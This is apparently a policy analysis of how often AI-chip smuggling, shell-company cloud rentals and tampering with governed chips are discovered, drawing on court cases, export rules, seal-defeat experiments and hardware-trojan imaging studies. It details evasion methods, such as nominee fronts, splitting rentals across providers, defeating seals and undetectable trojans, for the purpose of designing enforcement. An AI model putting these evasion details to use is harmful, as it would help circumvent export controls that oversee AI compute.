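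The $3.2 billion gap would amount to roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio of dollars to computing power that Epoch used for the Super Micro case. That is a little over a quarter of Epoch's median estimate. The conversion is rough, and adding the result to the documented cases could count some servers twice.

The gap could also have innocent causes. Import values usually include freight and insurance, countries treat goods in transit differently, and customs codes can group AI servers with laptops. High imports into Malaysia are even weaker evidence of smuggling, because the country has been building many data centres of its own. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) describes one such surge. It raised suspicions of rerouting but did not establish where the chips ended up.

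To identify a smuggler, an investigator needs records of individual shipments and purchases, not just a national trade gap. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit networks, used such records in *Covert Compute*. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, through companies without credentials and as part of much larger contracts.

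The 50 shipments are worth less than half of one percent of the Malaysian trade gap. The two figures cover somewhat different routes and periods, but the difference suggests that outsiders using such records can trace only a small share of smuggling to particular shipments. C4ADS considers its totals almost certainly too low. Its work on universities is also useful because it identifies the likely users of the chips, whereas most prosecutions target the people who moved them.

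### How long the schemes stayed hidden

Court cases give some idea of how long discovery takes. The table uses the start dates prosecutors allege, and its sizes measure different things, from completed exports to a failed order. *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) gives the start date for Super Micro. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) gives the details of EarthMade, a Californian computer firm, and *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) gives the chip counts for Janford Realtor.

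| Case | Alleged start | Earliest known suspicion | Charges or plea | Size | Months from start to charges or plea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand route | May 2023 | January 2024 (seller's questions) | March 2026 | $170 million order, not completed | 34 |
| EarthMade, California | 2023 | – | September 2026 | Over $300 million | 33 to 44 |
| Super Micro | October 2023 | By August 2025 (company audit) | March 2026 | $2.5 billion in sales, at least $510 million of it diverted in one short period | 29 |
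| Hao Global, Texas | October 2024 | – | October 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | 12 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | – | – | November 2025 | 400 A100 chips exported, 50 H200 chips stopped | – |
| Taiwan, nine defendants | – | – | August 2026 | 130 B300 servers, 74 of which allegedly reached China | – |

The schemes differed in how they got past controls. Janford Realtor posed as a property company. EarthMade's owner allegedly shipped servers to Malaysia and Singapore with false documents about who would use them, when exports to those countries needed no licence. EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Hao Global, which has admitted smuggling, falsified shipping papers and routed chips through Singapore and Malaysia. Prosecutors think chips worth about $50 million reached China, according to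 Covering Katy's *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China*.

In the Taiwanese case, prosecutors in Keelung described a senior manager at Nvidia as the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). They also charged employees of Super Micro. This case and the US charges against Super Micro's co-founder are reasons not to assume that people inside a supplier will always report a scheme, since some of them may be running it.

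In the four cases with dates in both columns, charges or a plea came between one year and nearly four years after the alleged start. Discovery can come much earlier than charges. The Thailand buyers drew suspicion after about eight months, and charges came 26 months after that. Super Micro's auditors were checking Company-1 no later than 22 months after the alleged start, and charges followed seven months later. Based on only these two cases, the delay before someone becomes suspicious is roughly eight months to two years.

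The average of these delays leaves out every scheme that is still hidden, so it would be a mistake to convert it directly into a discovery rate, for example by taking an average of two years to mean an h of 0.5 per year. US controls on these chips date only from October 2022, so no scheme to evade them could yet have stayed hidden for ten years and then been discovered.

If many schemes had all begun four years ago and h were 0.5, about 86% of them would have come to light by now, after an average of 1.4 years. If h were 0.1, a third would have, after an average of 1.9 years. A fivefold difference in the discovery rate thus changes the average delay by only about six months, too little to detect reliably from a handful of prosecutions. Leaving out the undiscovered schemes makes discovery look faster and more likely than it is. Prosecutors may add to this bias if they date a scheme from the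 first act they can prove when it began earlier.

The share of smuggling that comes to light is therefore more informative than the delay, despite its weaknesses. A share of 25% implies a detection rate of 0.29 per year if the time at risk is one year and 0.10 if it is three. Together with the 45% share, this gives a range of about 0.1 to 0.6 per year. The range is a judgement, and an analyst should test whether a conclusion holds outside it. Epoch's widest detection assumptions, 10% and 80%, would widen the range to about 0.03 to 1.6.

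These rates apply to the network that moves the chips. For the owner of chips already in China, the right formula is usually the one for chips that stay in use after discovery. Chips still in transit can be seized. In the Houston investigation, for example, US authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

### Staff, trackers and rewards

Past cases reflect how enforcement worked at the time, and enforcement is changing. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Officials will therefore be able to examine many orders before the chips leave, including orders like those EarthMade allegedly placed. Nvidia has also said it will appoint a compliance officer who reports to its chief executive and board.

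Commerce still needs people to do the checking. In 2025 CNAS reported that Commerce's export-control bureau had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. Dennis contrasts the scale of the alleged smuggling with the bureau's small budget. With so few staff abroad, inspections are likely to come late. In the Super Micro case, Commerce's inspectors arrived seven months after $510 million worth of servers had allegedly gone to China.

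Hidden trackers can partly make up for this. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed location devices in selected shipments of AI servers that they thought were at high risk of diversion. Because officials choose shipments they already suspect, trackers are probably more useful for proving a diversion and identifying its route than for uncovering schemes nobody suspects. Smugglers also know to look for them.

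Harithas proposes a more general system, in which chips would travel only with approved logistics firms and carry a tag from the point of sale. The firms would have to tell Commerce about any consignment that did not arrive on time, so that officials could make quick spot checks. This would help with goods that disappear in transit, but less with a case like Super Micro's, in which the servers allegedly reached Company-1 as planned and then left for China.

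Rewards for informers could expose smuggling even after the chips are delivered, because insiders still know about the scheme. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in April 2025, proposed paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that resulted from their information. On a $100 million fine, that would be $10 million to $30 million, probably more than most warehouse or sales staff would earn by keeping quiet.

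The effect of a reward for reporting a scheme depends heavily on how many people know about the scheme. If 20 people know and each has an independent 2% chance per year of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 33% per year. If a reward doubled each person's chance to 4%, the total would rise to about 56%. With only five such people, it would rise from about 10% to 18%. These figures are invented, and people in the same scheme do not decide independently, since they may share the profits or fear one another. But rewards should still raise the discovery rate more for a large smuggling network than for a small team.

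## Estimating how visible rentals through shell companies are

Renting chips moves no goods, so researchers can't use customs seizures or gaps in trade data to estimate how much of it is covert. Rentals do leave records, but cloud providers hold most of them and outsiders rarely see them.

### What a rental leaves behind

The records answer two separate questions: how much computing is going on, and who it is for.

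| Record | What it shows about the computing | What it shows about the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Number and type of chips, length of the lease | The company that signed, and any owners it declares |
| Payments | Rough size of the account | The paying bank account, and sometimes who funds it |
| Account records | Which logins started which jobs | Names, email addresses and devices, which may be false |
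| Network traffic | How much data moves in and out | Where users appear to be |
| Usage and power | Chip-hours, and how many chips work together | Almost nothing |

A shell company hides only who the computing is for. The provider may know how many chips a tenant used each hour and still not know who is behind the tenant. Some tenants lease whole servers and run their own encrypted software, which hides the content of the work as well.

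Better metering therefore does little by itself to expose a front company. It helps mainly when usage does not fit the customer's stated business. A small trading company that runs thousands of chips day and night on one job is suspicious in the same way as a buyer with more servers than its premises can hold.

### What changed in November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company had little reason to hide a rental from the US government. In January 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that US export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

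Buying chips was more restricted than renting them. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies (Holland & Knight, 2026), even when the buyer is in a third country (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore could thus rent chips that nobody could sell it without a licence.

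An interim final rule, in force since 19 November 2026, narrows that gap. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the fullest summary. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to or for a covered company. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

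"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold. Because TPP measures speed, the threshold limits how much computing power a tenant has at one time, not how long the tenant keeps it.

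Under US export regulations, knowing a fact includes being aware that it is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge from a deliberate refusal to investigate. A provider that ignored obvious warnings may therefore count as knowing, even though one deceived by a well-constructed front may not. The rule also requires data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect ownership (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule covers later changes of use, so a data centre that starts with permitted customers cannot switch freely to prohibited ones.

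Data centres that already provided significant computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. The exemption gives some tenants a reason to misdescribe their work as well as their identity, which makes usage records more useful in those cases.

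Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier remote access by Chinese companies "contestable". Whoever is right, many tenants had grounds to think they were acting lawfully and could sign contracts under their own names. The number of such rentals that came to light is therefore weak evidence of how easy it will be to find a tenant who now has to hide. If the visible rentals disappear after February 2027, Chinese companies may have stopped renting, obtained licences, dropped below the threshold or moved behind fronts, so the drop would not prove compliance.

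### How well identity checks work

The ultimate-parent test requires a provider to trace ownership, possibly through several countries, and public filings are an unreliable guide. Most US states require companies to file reports that may name their officers or managers, but GAO (2026), the US Congress's audit office, warns that these people may not be the real owners. In March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring domestic companies to report their owners to the government, although foreign firms still have to, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Financial crime watchdog calls for countries to come clean on shell companies* (2025).

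Even an honest provider may be unable to get the information. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026), which discusses a separate US rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms, found no commercial screening tool that could add up ownership stakes across the different blacklists. It also warns that European privacy law and Chinese anti-sanctions law may forbid obtaining the data. Nominees, who appear on paper in place of the person in control, are another obstacle. Nielson and Sharman's *Signatures for Sale* studies how criminals abuse such arrangements, drawing on thousands of requests that researchers posing as customers sent to sellers of shell companies.

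The real user need not own the company that rents the chips, because an independent middleman could rent them and pass on the access. The words "to or for" in the rule seem to cover this arrangement, but even a perfect register of owners would not reveal it.

The best evidence on identity checks comes from Global Shell Games, a field experiment run in 2011 and 2012. *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, reports that the team invented 21 customers and sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms that set up companies for others. International standards required these firms to demand certified proof of identity. Of the replies, 48% did not demand proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity document.

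Many firms did not reply, so the proportion of all approaches that succeeded was lower. Outside the United States, about 25% of baseline emails, which came from a customer in a wealthy country with little corruption, led to an offer without full identity checks. Reminding firms of the rules did not lower this figure, which was still 25% when the email mentioned the international standard and 27% when it also mentioned legal penalties. Firms were more careful when there was an obvious warning sign, and the figure fell to 16% when the customer's profile suggested a link to terrorism.

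An untraceable company was three times as easy to obtain from firms in rich countries as from firms in tax havens. Of 108 baseline offers from US firms, three came with a demand for proper identification. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues) likewise found that firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, complied less than those in developing countries. A compute provider should not assume a company is safe because it is registered in a respectable place.

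Newer tests have examined banks. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, formed shell companies with different levels of apparent risk and used them to request accounts from all the world's internationally connected banks. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reported that the three researchers had found banks and other financial firms still accepting customers who might pose a high risk of financial crime. This matters for rental because a provider may take a working bank account as a sign that someone else has already checked the customer.

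These experiments measure how easily someone can get a shell company that hides their identity, not how long it would keep hiding them from a cloud provider. A provider has more reason to investigate a tenant who wants hundreds of chips than an incorporation agent has to investigate someone buying a cheap company by email, so the agents' failure rate is a poor estimate of the providers'.

Repeated checks during a contract also matter more than checks at its start, because they add to the discovery rate h. If a yearly review caught 20% of the fronts still hidden, it would add about 0.22 per year to h. Refusals at the start add very little to the cost of a large rental unless the provider reports them to someone who can warn other providers or open an investigation. Suppose, with invented figures, that providers turn away 75% of fronts and each attempt costs the attacker $5,000. The attacker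 would need four attempts on average, at a total cost of $20,000, or about $26 per chip for a tenant renting 760 chips.

However, a more suspicious provider would also flag more honest customers. In a 2023 study cited by BNN Bloomberg, the financial data company Moody's examined 472 million companies and found that nearly 20 million, about 4%, had at least one feature that could indicate a shell. If a provider had 1,000 customers, five of them fronts, and its test flagged 90% of fronts and 4% of honest customers, it would flag about 44 customers, of whom only four or five would be fronts. The provider would have to investigate every flagged customer or risk cutting off dozens of legitimate ones.

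### Chinese-owned firms in California

One recent case shows what outsiders can and cannot learn from public records. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported on 25 November that at least two Nvidia customers in California had Chinese owners. One was RiCloud AI, a data-centre firm in San Jose. Its parent is based in Shenzhen and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, but Nvidia's filings classify sales to RiCloud as domestic, according to *CBS Investigation* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the CBS report. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after it was incorporated.

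The reporters also found that in 2026 RiCloud agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia B300 chips, for $120 million, to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky. At the usual eight chips per server, that is 2,400 chips, which would be more than three times the new threshold even if each were only as powerful as an H100. A mismatch between a customer's history and its order is a warning sign that a provider can check for without access to anyone's data. The lease does not show that Agencia is a front, since a company can change its business.

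CBS published its findings about 13 months after RiCloud's incorporation. That interval is a poor guide to how long a shell company can go undetected, because RiCloud's parent is a listed company and anyone could look up who owned RiCloud. A front with a nominee owner and an unremarkable business history would probably take longer to find, and might never be found.

The licence requirement may not cover chips that a Chinese-owned firm buys in California and keeps there, because it applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, and Wiley's alert describes it as aimed at foreign data centres. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) notes that some of the firms CBS examined later leased or sold chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Each extra lease puts another company between the chips' owner and whoever uses them.

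Partial ownership is even harder to classify. CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026) reported on 4 December that the Chinese government owns part of one of Nvidia's main partners in Southeast Asia. A minority stake does not necessarily make the owner an ultimate parent, so a provider could apply the test correctly and still serve a company that China has some influence over.

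Sometimes the provider itself is under suspicion. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports suspicions that Megaspeed, the Singaporean company with the gap in its chip count, sold remote access to Chinese companies. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed in late November, and the Justice Department is investigating it, according to Faisal. Counting chips may expose smuggling, but even if all of Megaspeed's chips were in place, a count would not show who was using them.

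### Splitting work across providers

A tenant could try to draw less attention by renting from several providers. The rule partly addresses this by counting the combined computing power of "linked data centers" toward its threshold, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Unconnected sites run by different companies seem to fall outside this definition. These details could change, since public comment is open until 19 January 2027 and Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and how computing power is added up key subjects for comment.

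Separate experiments, or copies of a finished model answering users' questions, are easy to split across sites because they need little contact with one another. Training one large model across distant sites is harder because the sites must exchange data repeatedly, which slows the work and creates traffic that a provider can notice. This exchange may also make the sites "linked" in the rule's sense. Methods that exchange data less often reduce the difficulty, so large training runs will not necessarily need a single site.

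Whether splitting a contract among providers helps the tenant also depends on whether one discovery leads to the others. Assume, again with invented figures, that a single large contract has a discovery rate of 0.2 per year, and that dividing it among ten providers makes each contract less conspicuous, with a rate of 0.05. If discoveries are independent, the chance that at least one provider discovers its contract within a year rises from 18% to 39%. But if the providers do not share what they find, the tenant loses only a tenth of its computing power to that discovery, and the discovery rate for each chip is 0.05 instead of 0.2. If the first discovery leads investigators to the other nine contracts, every chip has a combined rate of 0.5, which is worse for the tenant than the single contract.

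Communication among providers therefore matters as much as each provider's vigilance. No single provider can see the total compute a customer rents, but the same nominee, paying bank or network address may appear in several providers' records. A regulator who could compare those records could find connections that each provider would miss.

### How quickly discovery can end access

No published data support a direct estimate of h for rentals by tenants who are trying to hide. A reasonable working range is 0.05 to 0.5 per year, which implies a chance of discovery of about 5% to 39% over a one-year lease. The low end suits a careful front company whose provider checks it only once, and the high end suits a large contract with repeated checks and an implausible tenant. This range is a judgement, supported by less evidence than the range for smuggling.

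A provider that is willing to act can disable an account within minutes, without finding or seizing any hardware, so discovery can end use faster with rental than with smuggling or chip tampering. But a provider may hesitate to drop a customer worth $120 million on suspicion alone, and one that is part of the scheme will not act at all. Blacklisting such a provider can stop it from buying more chips, but does not switch off the ones it has.

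Fast disconnection also can't take back a model that the tenant has already trained and copied elsewhere. At a discovery rate of 0.05 to 0.5 per year, a three-month training run has an 88% to 99% chance of finishing before anyone discovers it. To have an even chance of interrupting the run, defenders would need a rate of about 2.8 per year, which means finding half of covert tenants within about three months.

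## Estimating how visible tampering with installed chips is

Smugglers have to get chips past sellers, shippers and customs officers, and a tenant behind a shell company has to keep deceiving a cloud provider. A firm that tampers with its own chips can avoid both problems by buying them lawfully, installing them at the address it declared and leaving them there. Its export papers are accurate, nothing crosses a border after the alteration, and an auditor who counts the servers finds the right number of real ones. In the Super Micro case, by contrast, inspectors allegedly saw dummy servers.

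Tampering also needs few outsiders, and the whole team may work for the same employer. With fewer people involved, there is a lower chance that someone reports the scheme.

These advantages depend on holding the chips lawfully, so a smuggler who also tampers does not have them.

### Signs that may give tampering away

Physical tampering tends to leave marks, such as a broken seal, a scratched cover or a replaced part. The marks can last as long as the machine does, but they expose the tamperer only if the machine is opened by someone who knows what an untouched one looks like.

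Remote attestation can detect tampering much faster. If an attacker has replaced a chip's firmware and the chip still measures that firmware correctly, its next report will not match the manufacturer's records, so a daily check could expose the change within a day. Attestation does not help if the tampering leaves the measured software unchanged, or if the attacker controls the part of the chip that does the measuring.

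An attacker may prefer that an altered chip stop reporting rather than report a failure, because chips also stop reporting when they break, lose their connection or go into storage. Suppose 2% to 4% of chips at ordinary sites stop reporting each year (invented figures). A site with 10,000 chips would then have 200 to 400 silent chips in a year, and 50 altered ones among them would not stand out. A regulator can make missed reports more informative by requiring the owner to produce every silent chip or proof of its destruction.

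Repairs create another risk for the attacker, since a manufacturer's technician may notice an alteration on a returned chip. The attacker can avoid this by not returning altered chips, but then has to pay for replacements, and it is unusual for a large customer never to make a warranty claim. The engineers who altered the chips remain a risk for years, even after they leave the firm.

A chip that runs beyond its permitted limit may also draw more power than it should. Data centres already meter their electricity, but Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate. Software that also analyses network traffic and processor activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but on clusters whose users had no reason to disguise their work. Nobody has systematically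 tested such software against users who do.

The H100 already counts its own operations, but Ansari considers those counters the weakest basis for metering that must withstand an adversary, because firmware can access them and Nvidia designed them for debugging. An electricity meter outside the server is less precise, but an attacker who controls the chip does not automatically control the meter.

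### Single chips, shared flaws and production runs

The visibility of these signs depends on the method of tampering. The table compares tampering with chips individually, exploiting a single software flaw across a fleet, and compromising chips during manufacture.

| | Individual chips | Shared software flaw | Manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to know | Engineers and technicians, more of them as the number of chips grows | A small team | Someone with access to the design files or the factory |
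| Where traces appear | On each altered chip and its server | In firmware records, attestation reports and unusual behaviour | In the circuit, from the day the chip leaves the factory |
| What an investigator needs for comparison | An untouched chip | The manufacturer's record of the correct software | The original design files |
| What one discovery exposes | One chip, with good reason to open the rest | Potentially every chip with the flaw, whoever owns it | Potentially the whole run |

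Tampering with individual chips becomes more visible as the attacker gains more computing power, because each additional chip bears marks and takes more hours of skilled labour. Physical inspection is best suited to this form of tampering.

Tampering that exploits a software flaw may leave no physical trace, however many chips it affects. Attestation is the natural defence, but if it misses the alteration, opening the server will probably not help. However, the attacker depends on nobody else finding the flaw. An unconnected researcher may report it, and the manufacturer may issue a fix, after which chips that never receive the update become conspicuous. The attacker could lose access this way without anyone learning of the tampering, so an analyst should estimate the rate at which flaws are discovered separately from the rate at which attackers are detected.

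If chips are compromised during manufacture, the data centre's operators may be unable to detect it, because they have no unaltered chip of the same kind to compare with theirs. But every affected chip contains the evidence, including any that the manufacturer or a regulator has kept, and the attacker cannot remove it from chips that other people hold.

### Seals, radio alarms and microscopes

Experiments on other equipment give some idea of how often a determined inspector finds tampering. The most discouraging results are for seals, which are meant to show that someone has opened a container. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) describes how Johnston's team at Los Alamos, a US national laboratory, tried to defeat 244 designs. Half were for high-security uses, and 46 were in use to safeguard nuclear material. Defeating a seal meant removing it and then putting it back, or replacing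 it with a counterfeit, without detection.

They defeated all 244 seals. Defeating a seal took a median of 43 seconds and a mean of 1.4 minutes, although becoming proficient often took much longer. Tools and supplies for the first attack on a design cost a median of $5. Expensive seals were barely better than cheap ones, since each extra dollar spent on a seal added only 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat it. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) had reported similar results for 198 seals, with 289 demonstrated attacks and at least one for each seal.

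These times matter even less for an AI server than for a cargo container, because a data centre's owner has months alone with its servers, while a thief may have only minutes with a container. Technicians also open servers for legitimate repairs, so each broken seal would need a record of who broke it and why, and an owner could blame a suspicious break on maintenance.

Detecting tampering can depend as much on the inspector as on the seal. At a conference on security seals, Johnston's team asked 72 tamper-detection experts to pick out food and drug packages that an undergraduate had quickly tampered with. The experts did no better than chance. The test used packages rather than servers, but it is a reason not to assume that a qualified inspector will notice an unfamiliar alteration. Johnston does not conclude that seals are useless, and about 60% of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures.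 These were often changes in how people install and check the seal, such as giving the inspector a genuine one for comparison.

Johnston also proposes an "anti-evidence" seal, which is more promising for chips. It stores a secret and erases it at the first sign of intrusion. An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of a break-in until someone inspects it, which gives the attacker time to repair or replace it. With an anti-evidence seal, the attacker has nothing to repair and has to guess the secret when the inspector asks for it. Even if the secret is only two bytes long, the chance of guessing it is 1 in 65,536. An inspector who has to report the secret to headquarters also cannot pretend to have made the check. The enclosure whose irregularities generate a cryptographic key works on the same principle, with a remote attestation check in place of the inspector.

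Both designs need a sensor that reliably detects an intrusion. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) tested one for whole servers. They placed antennas in a metal case and recorded how radio waves travelled between them. Opening the case or inserting an object changes the pattern and raises an alarm. To simulate an intruder reading signals from the circuit board, they had a robot lower metal needles through holes in the lid.

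In an empty box, the system could detect a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm deep. The harder test ran for ten days on a working server, with spinning fans and processors that alternated between idling and full load. This needle was 1 mm thick and went 40 mm deep. Using a laboratory instrument, Staat and colleagues detected it at 114 to 116 of 117 positions (at least 97%). With radio chips costing less than $5 each, they detected it at 90 to 108 (77% to 92%).

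All 117 positions were in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The needle could reach 170 positions in total, so if the better system had missed all the others, its detection rate would have been about 67%. More antennas could improve coverage. The false alarm rate is more uncertain. Staat and colleagues set the threshold so that no reading from the untouched server counted as tampering, but they monitored only one server, for ten days. Even one false alarm per server every three years would mean almost one a day in a cluster of 1,000 servers.

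The experiment also assumed that the server's owner wants the alarm to work, but the owner of a governed chip may be the attacker. Staat and colleagues see an advantage in letting an operator open the case for maintenance and then record a new baseline, but a dishonest owner could do the same after tampering. The alarm would therefore need a reset that only the manufacturer or a regulator could authorise. It would also need a battery, because it has to treat a loss of power as possible tampering.

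*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) identifies further weaknesses, including manipulation of the radio signal, environmental noise and rules on radio frequency use. It reports that adding a surface that changes how the waves reflect improves sensitivity and robustness. None of this would reveal a software flaw that an attacker exploits without opening the case.

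Seals and radio alarms cannot detect a chip that someone altered before it left the factory, so an investigator has to look at the circuit. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether microscope images could reveal small changes in four chips. The chips came from four manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres), where smaller numbers mean newer, finer processes. One team made ten changes per chip, and another searched for them without knowing what or where they were. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains that the first team could not alter finished chips, so it altered the design files instead, so that the genuine chips no longer matched them.

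The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, the small standard circuits from which designers build a chip. They found every change on the three older chips. On the 28-nanometre chip, they found all four added cells but only three of the six replaced ones. They also flagged 517 unaltered cells, 360 of them on that same chip. Dust caused some of these false alarms.

The 37 out of 40 is a detection rate per changed cell, so imaging is more likely to expose a chip with several changes than a chip with one. But the rate also depends on who chose the changes. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the images with a better method and missed none of the changes. They also found that all four chips used some cells that do different things but look identical or nearly identical in the images. These lookalikes were most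 common on the 28-nanometre chip. As a demonstration, they designed a backdoor for a small processor that this kind of imaging would not reveal. A chip designer can identify the lookalikes in advance and avoid using them, which Dorschel and colleagues expect would have little effect on the chip's size or speed.

Scaling the method up to AI chips would be hard. Imaging took about 23 to 53 hours per chip, for areas of one to two square millimetres. The main processor of an H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so at the pace achieved on the 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image it, and the H100's features are much finer. Investigators could save time by imaging only the circuits that enforce the limits, unless the designer has scattered them across the chip, as *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes.

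Preparing a chip for this kind of imaging also destroys it, and the comparison requires design files that the manufacturer may not want to share. The method therefore suits laboratory checks of a few chips from each production run, but is of little use to an inspector who must leave a data centre's chips working.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose an owner has tampered with a share f of its chips, and an inspector examines n of them at random with a test that recognises a tampered chip with probability s, known as its sensitivity. The chance that any one examined chip is tampered with and the test recognises it is sf. The inspector misses everything only if this fails to happen n times in a row, so the chance of finding at least one tampered chip is

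1 - (1 - sf)^n

If the owner has tampered with 1% of its chips and the inspector examines 300, a perfect test has a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. A test with a sensitivity of 0.5 has a 78% chance. These figures assume a large stock. At a site with only 1,000 chips, ten of them altered, a perfect test of 300 different chips would have a 97% chance.

The table shows how many chips an inspector must examine for a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered chip. This number is about 3 divided by sf.

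| Share of chips tampered with | Perfect test | Sensitivity 0.5 | Sensitivity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |

An attacker can stay hidden by altering very few chips, but gains little computing power. A firm that wants thousands of ungoverned chips has to alter a large share of its stock or own an enormous number of chips. Even modest inspections can therefore be a serious threat to a large operation that tampers with chips individually.

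The formula also gives a discovery rate. When sf is small, an annual inspection adds about nsf to h. If the owner has altered 1% of the chips, examining 30 of them with a sensitivity of 0.5 adds 0.15 per year, and examining 300 adds 1.5.

The most doubtful assumption is that the test succeeds or fails independently on each chip. A sensitivity of 0.5 could mean that the inspector misses half of the altered chips at random, or that the attacker's method has a 50% chance of defeating the test on all of them. In the second case, examining 300 chips gives about a 48% chance of discovery, not 78%, and no sample size can raise it above 50%. The seal experiments suggest that this case is realistic, because a method that works on one seal will often work on others of the same design. Adding a second, unrelated test may therefore help an inspector more than doubling the sample.

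The same problem is more severe for a shared software flaw or a compromised production run. If every chip is affected, f is 100% and a perfect test would need only one chip. Testing more chips adds little if the test cannot detect the alteration. But because one or two chips may be enough, a slow test that destroys them becomes practical.

False alarms limit what inspectors can do with a positive result. If a test with a sensitivity of 0.5 also wrongly flags 1% of untouched chips, an inspection of 300 chips with 1% tampering will produce on average three false alarms and 1.5 correct detections. The experts who guessed at Johnston's packages are an extreme case, since labeling packages at random catches half of the tampered ones but also wrongly flags half of the untouched ones.

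The inspector also has to choose the sample. An owner who knows which racks the inspector will open can fill them with untouched chips, and one who knows the date can move altered chips elsewhere.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Most current proposals for governed chips focus on location, which limits their ability to detect tampering. A chip that someone has altered and left in place passes a location check. A chip moved to an undeclared building across town also passes, because locating it by timing signals over the internet is precise only to tens or hundreds of kilometres at best.

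The checks can still expose some tampering. If an attacker has copied a chip's private key, replies under that chip's identity may come from places too far apart for one chip to have sent them all. Tampering that disrupts the reporting software may cause the chip to miss a check-in. But a valid reply does not show whether a limit on the chip's use still works.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification for exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require mechanisms that allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, as far as is practicable with techniques available when the law takes effect. Commerce could choose among several kinds of mechanism,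 which according to Newsroom America include facility inspections, statements by the companies themselves, and signals that reveal a chip's location.

These options would differ greatly in their effect on tampering. A company's own statement that its chips are in place would not show whether they had been altered. The bill describes inspections as "periodic on-site audits or inventories", and an inventory may only involve counting chips, which would detect almost no tampering. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that periodic visits need not be random or at short notice. The objection is sound because the sampling formula depends heavily on random selection. Commerce could presumably fix this in the detailed rules.

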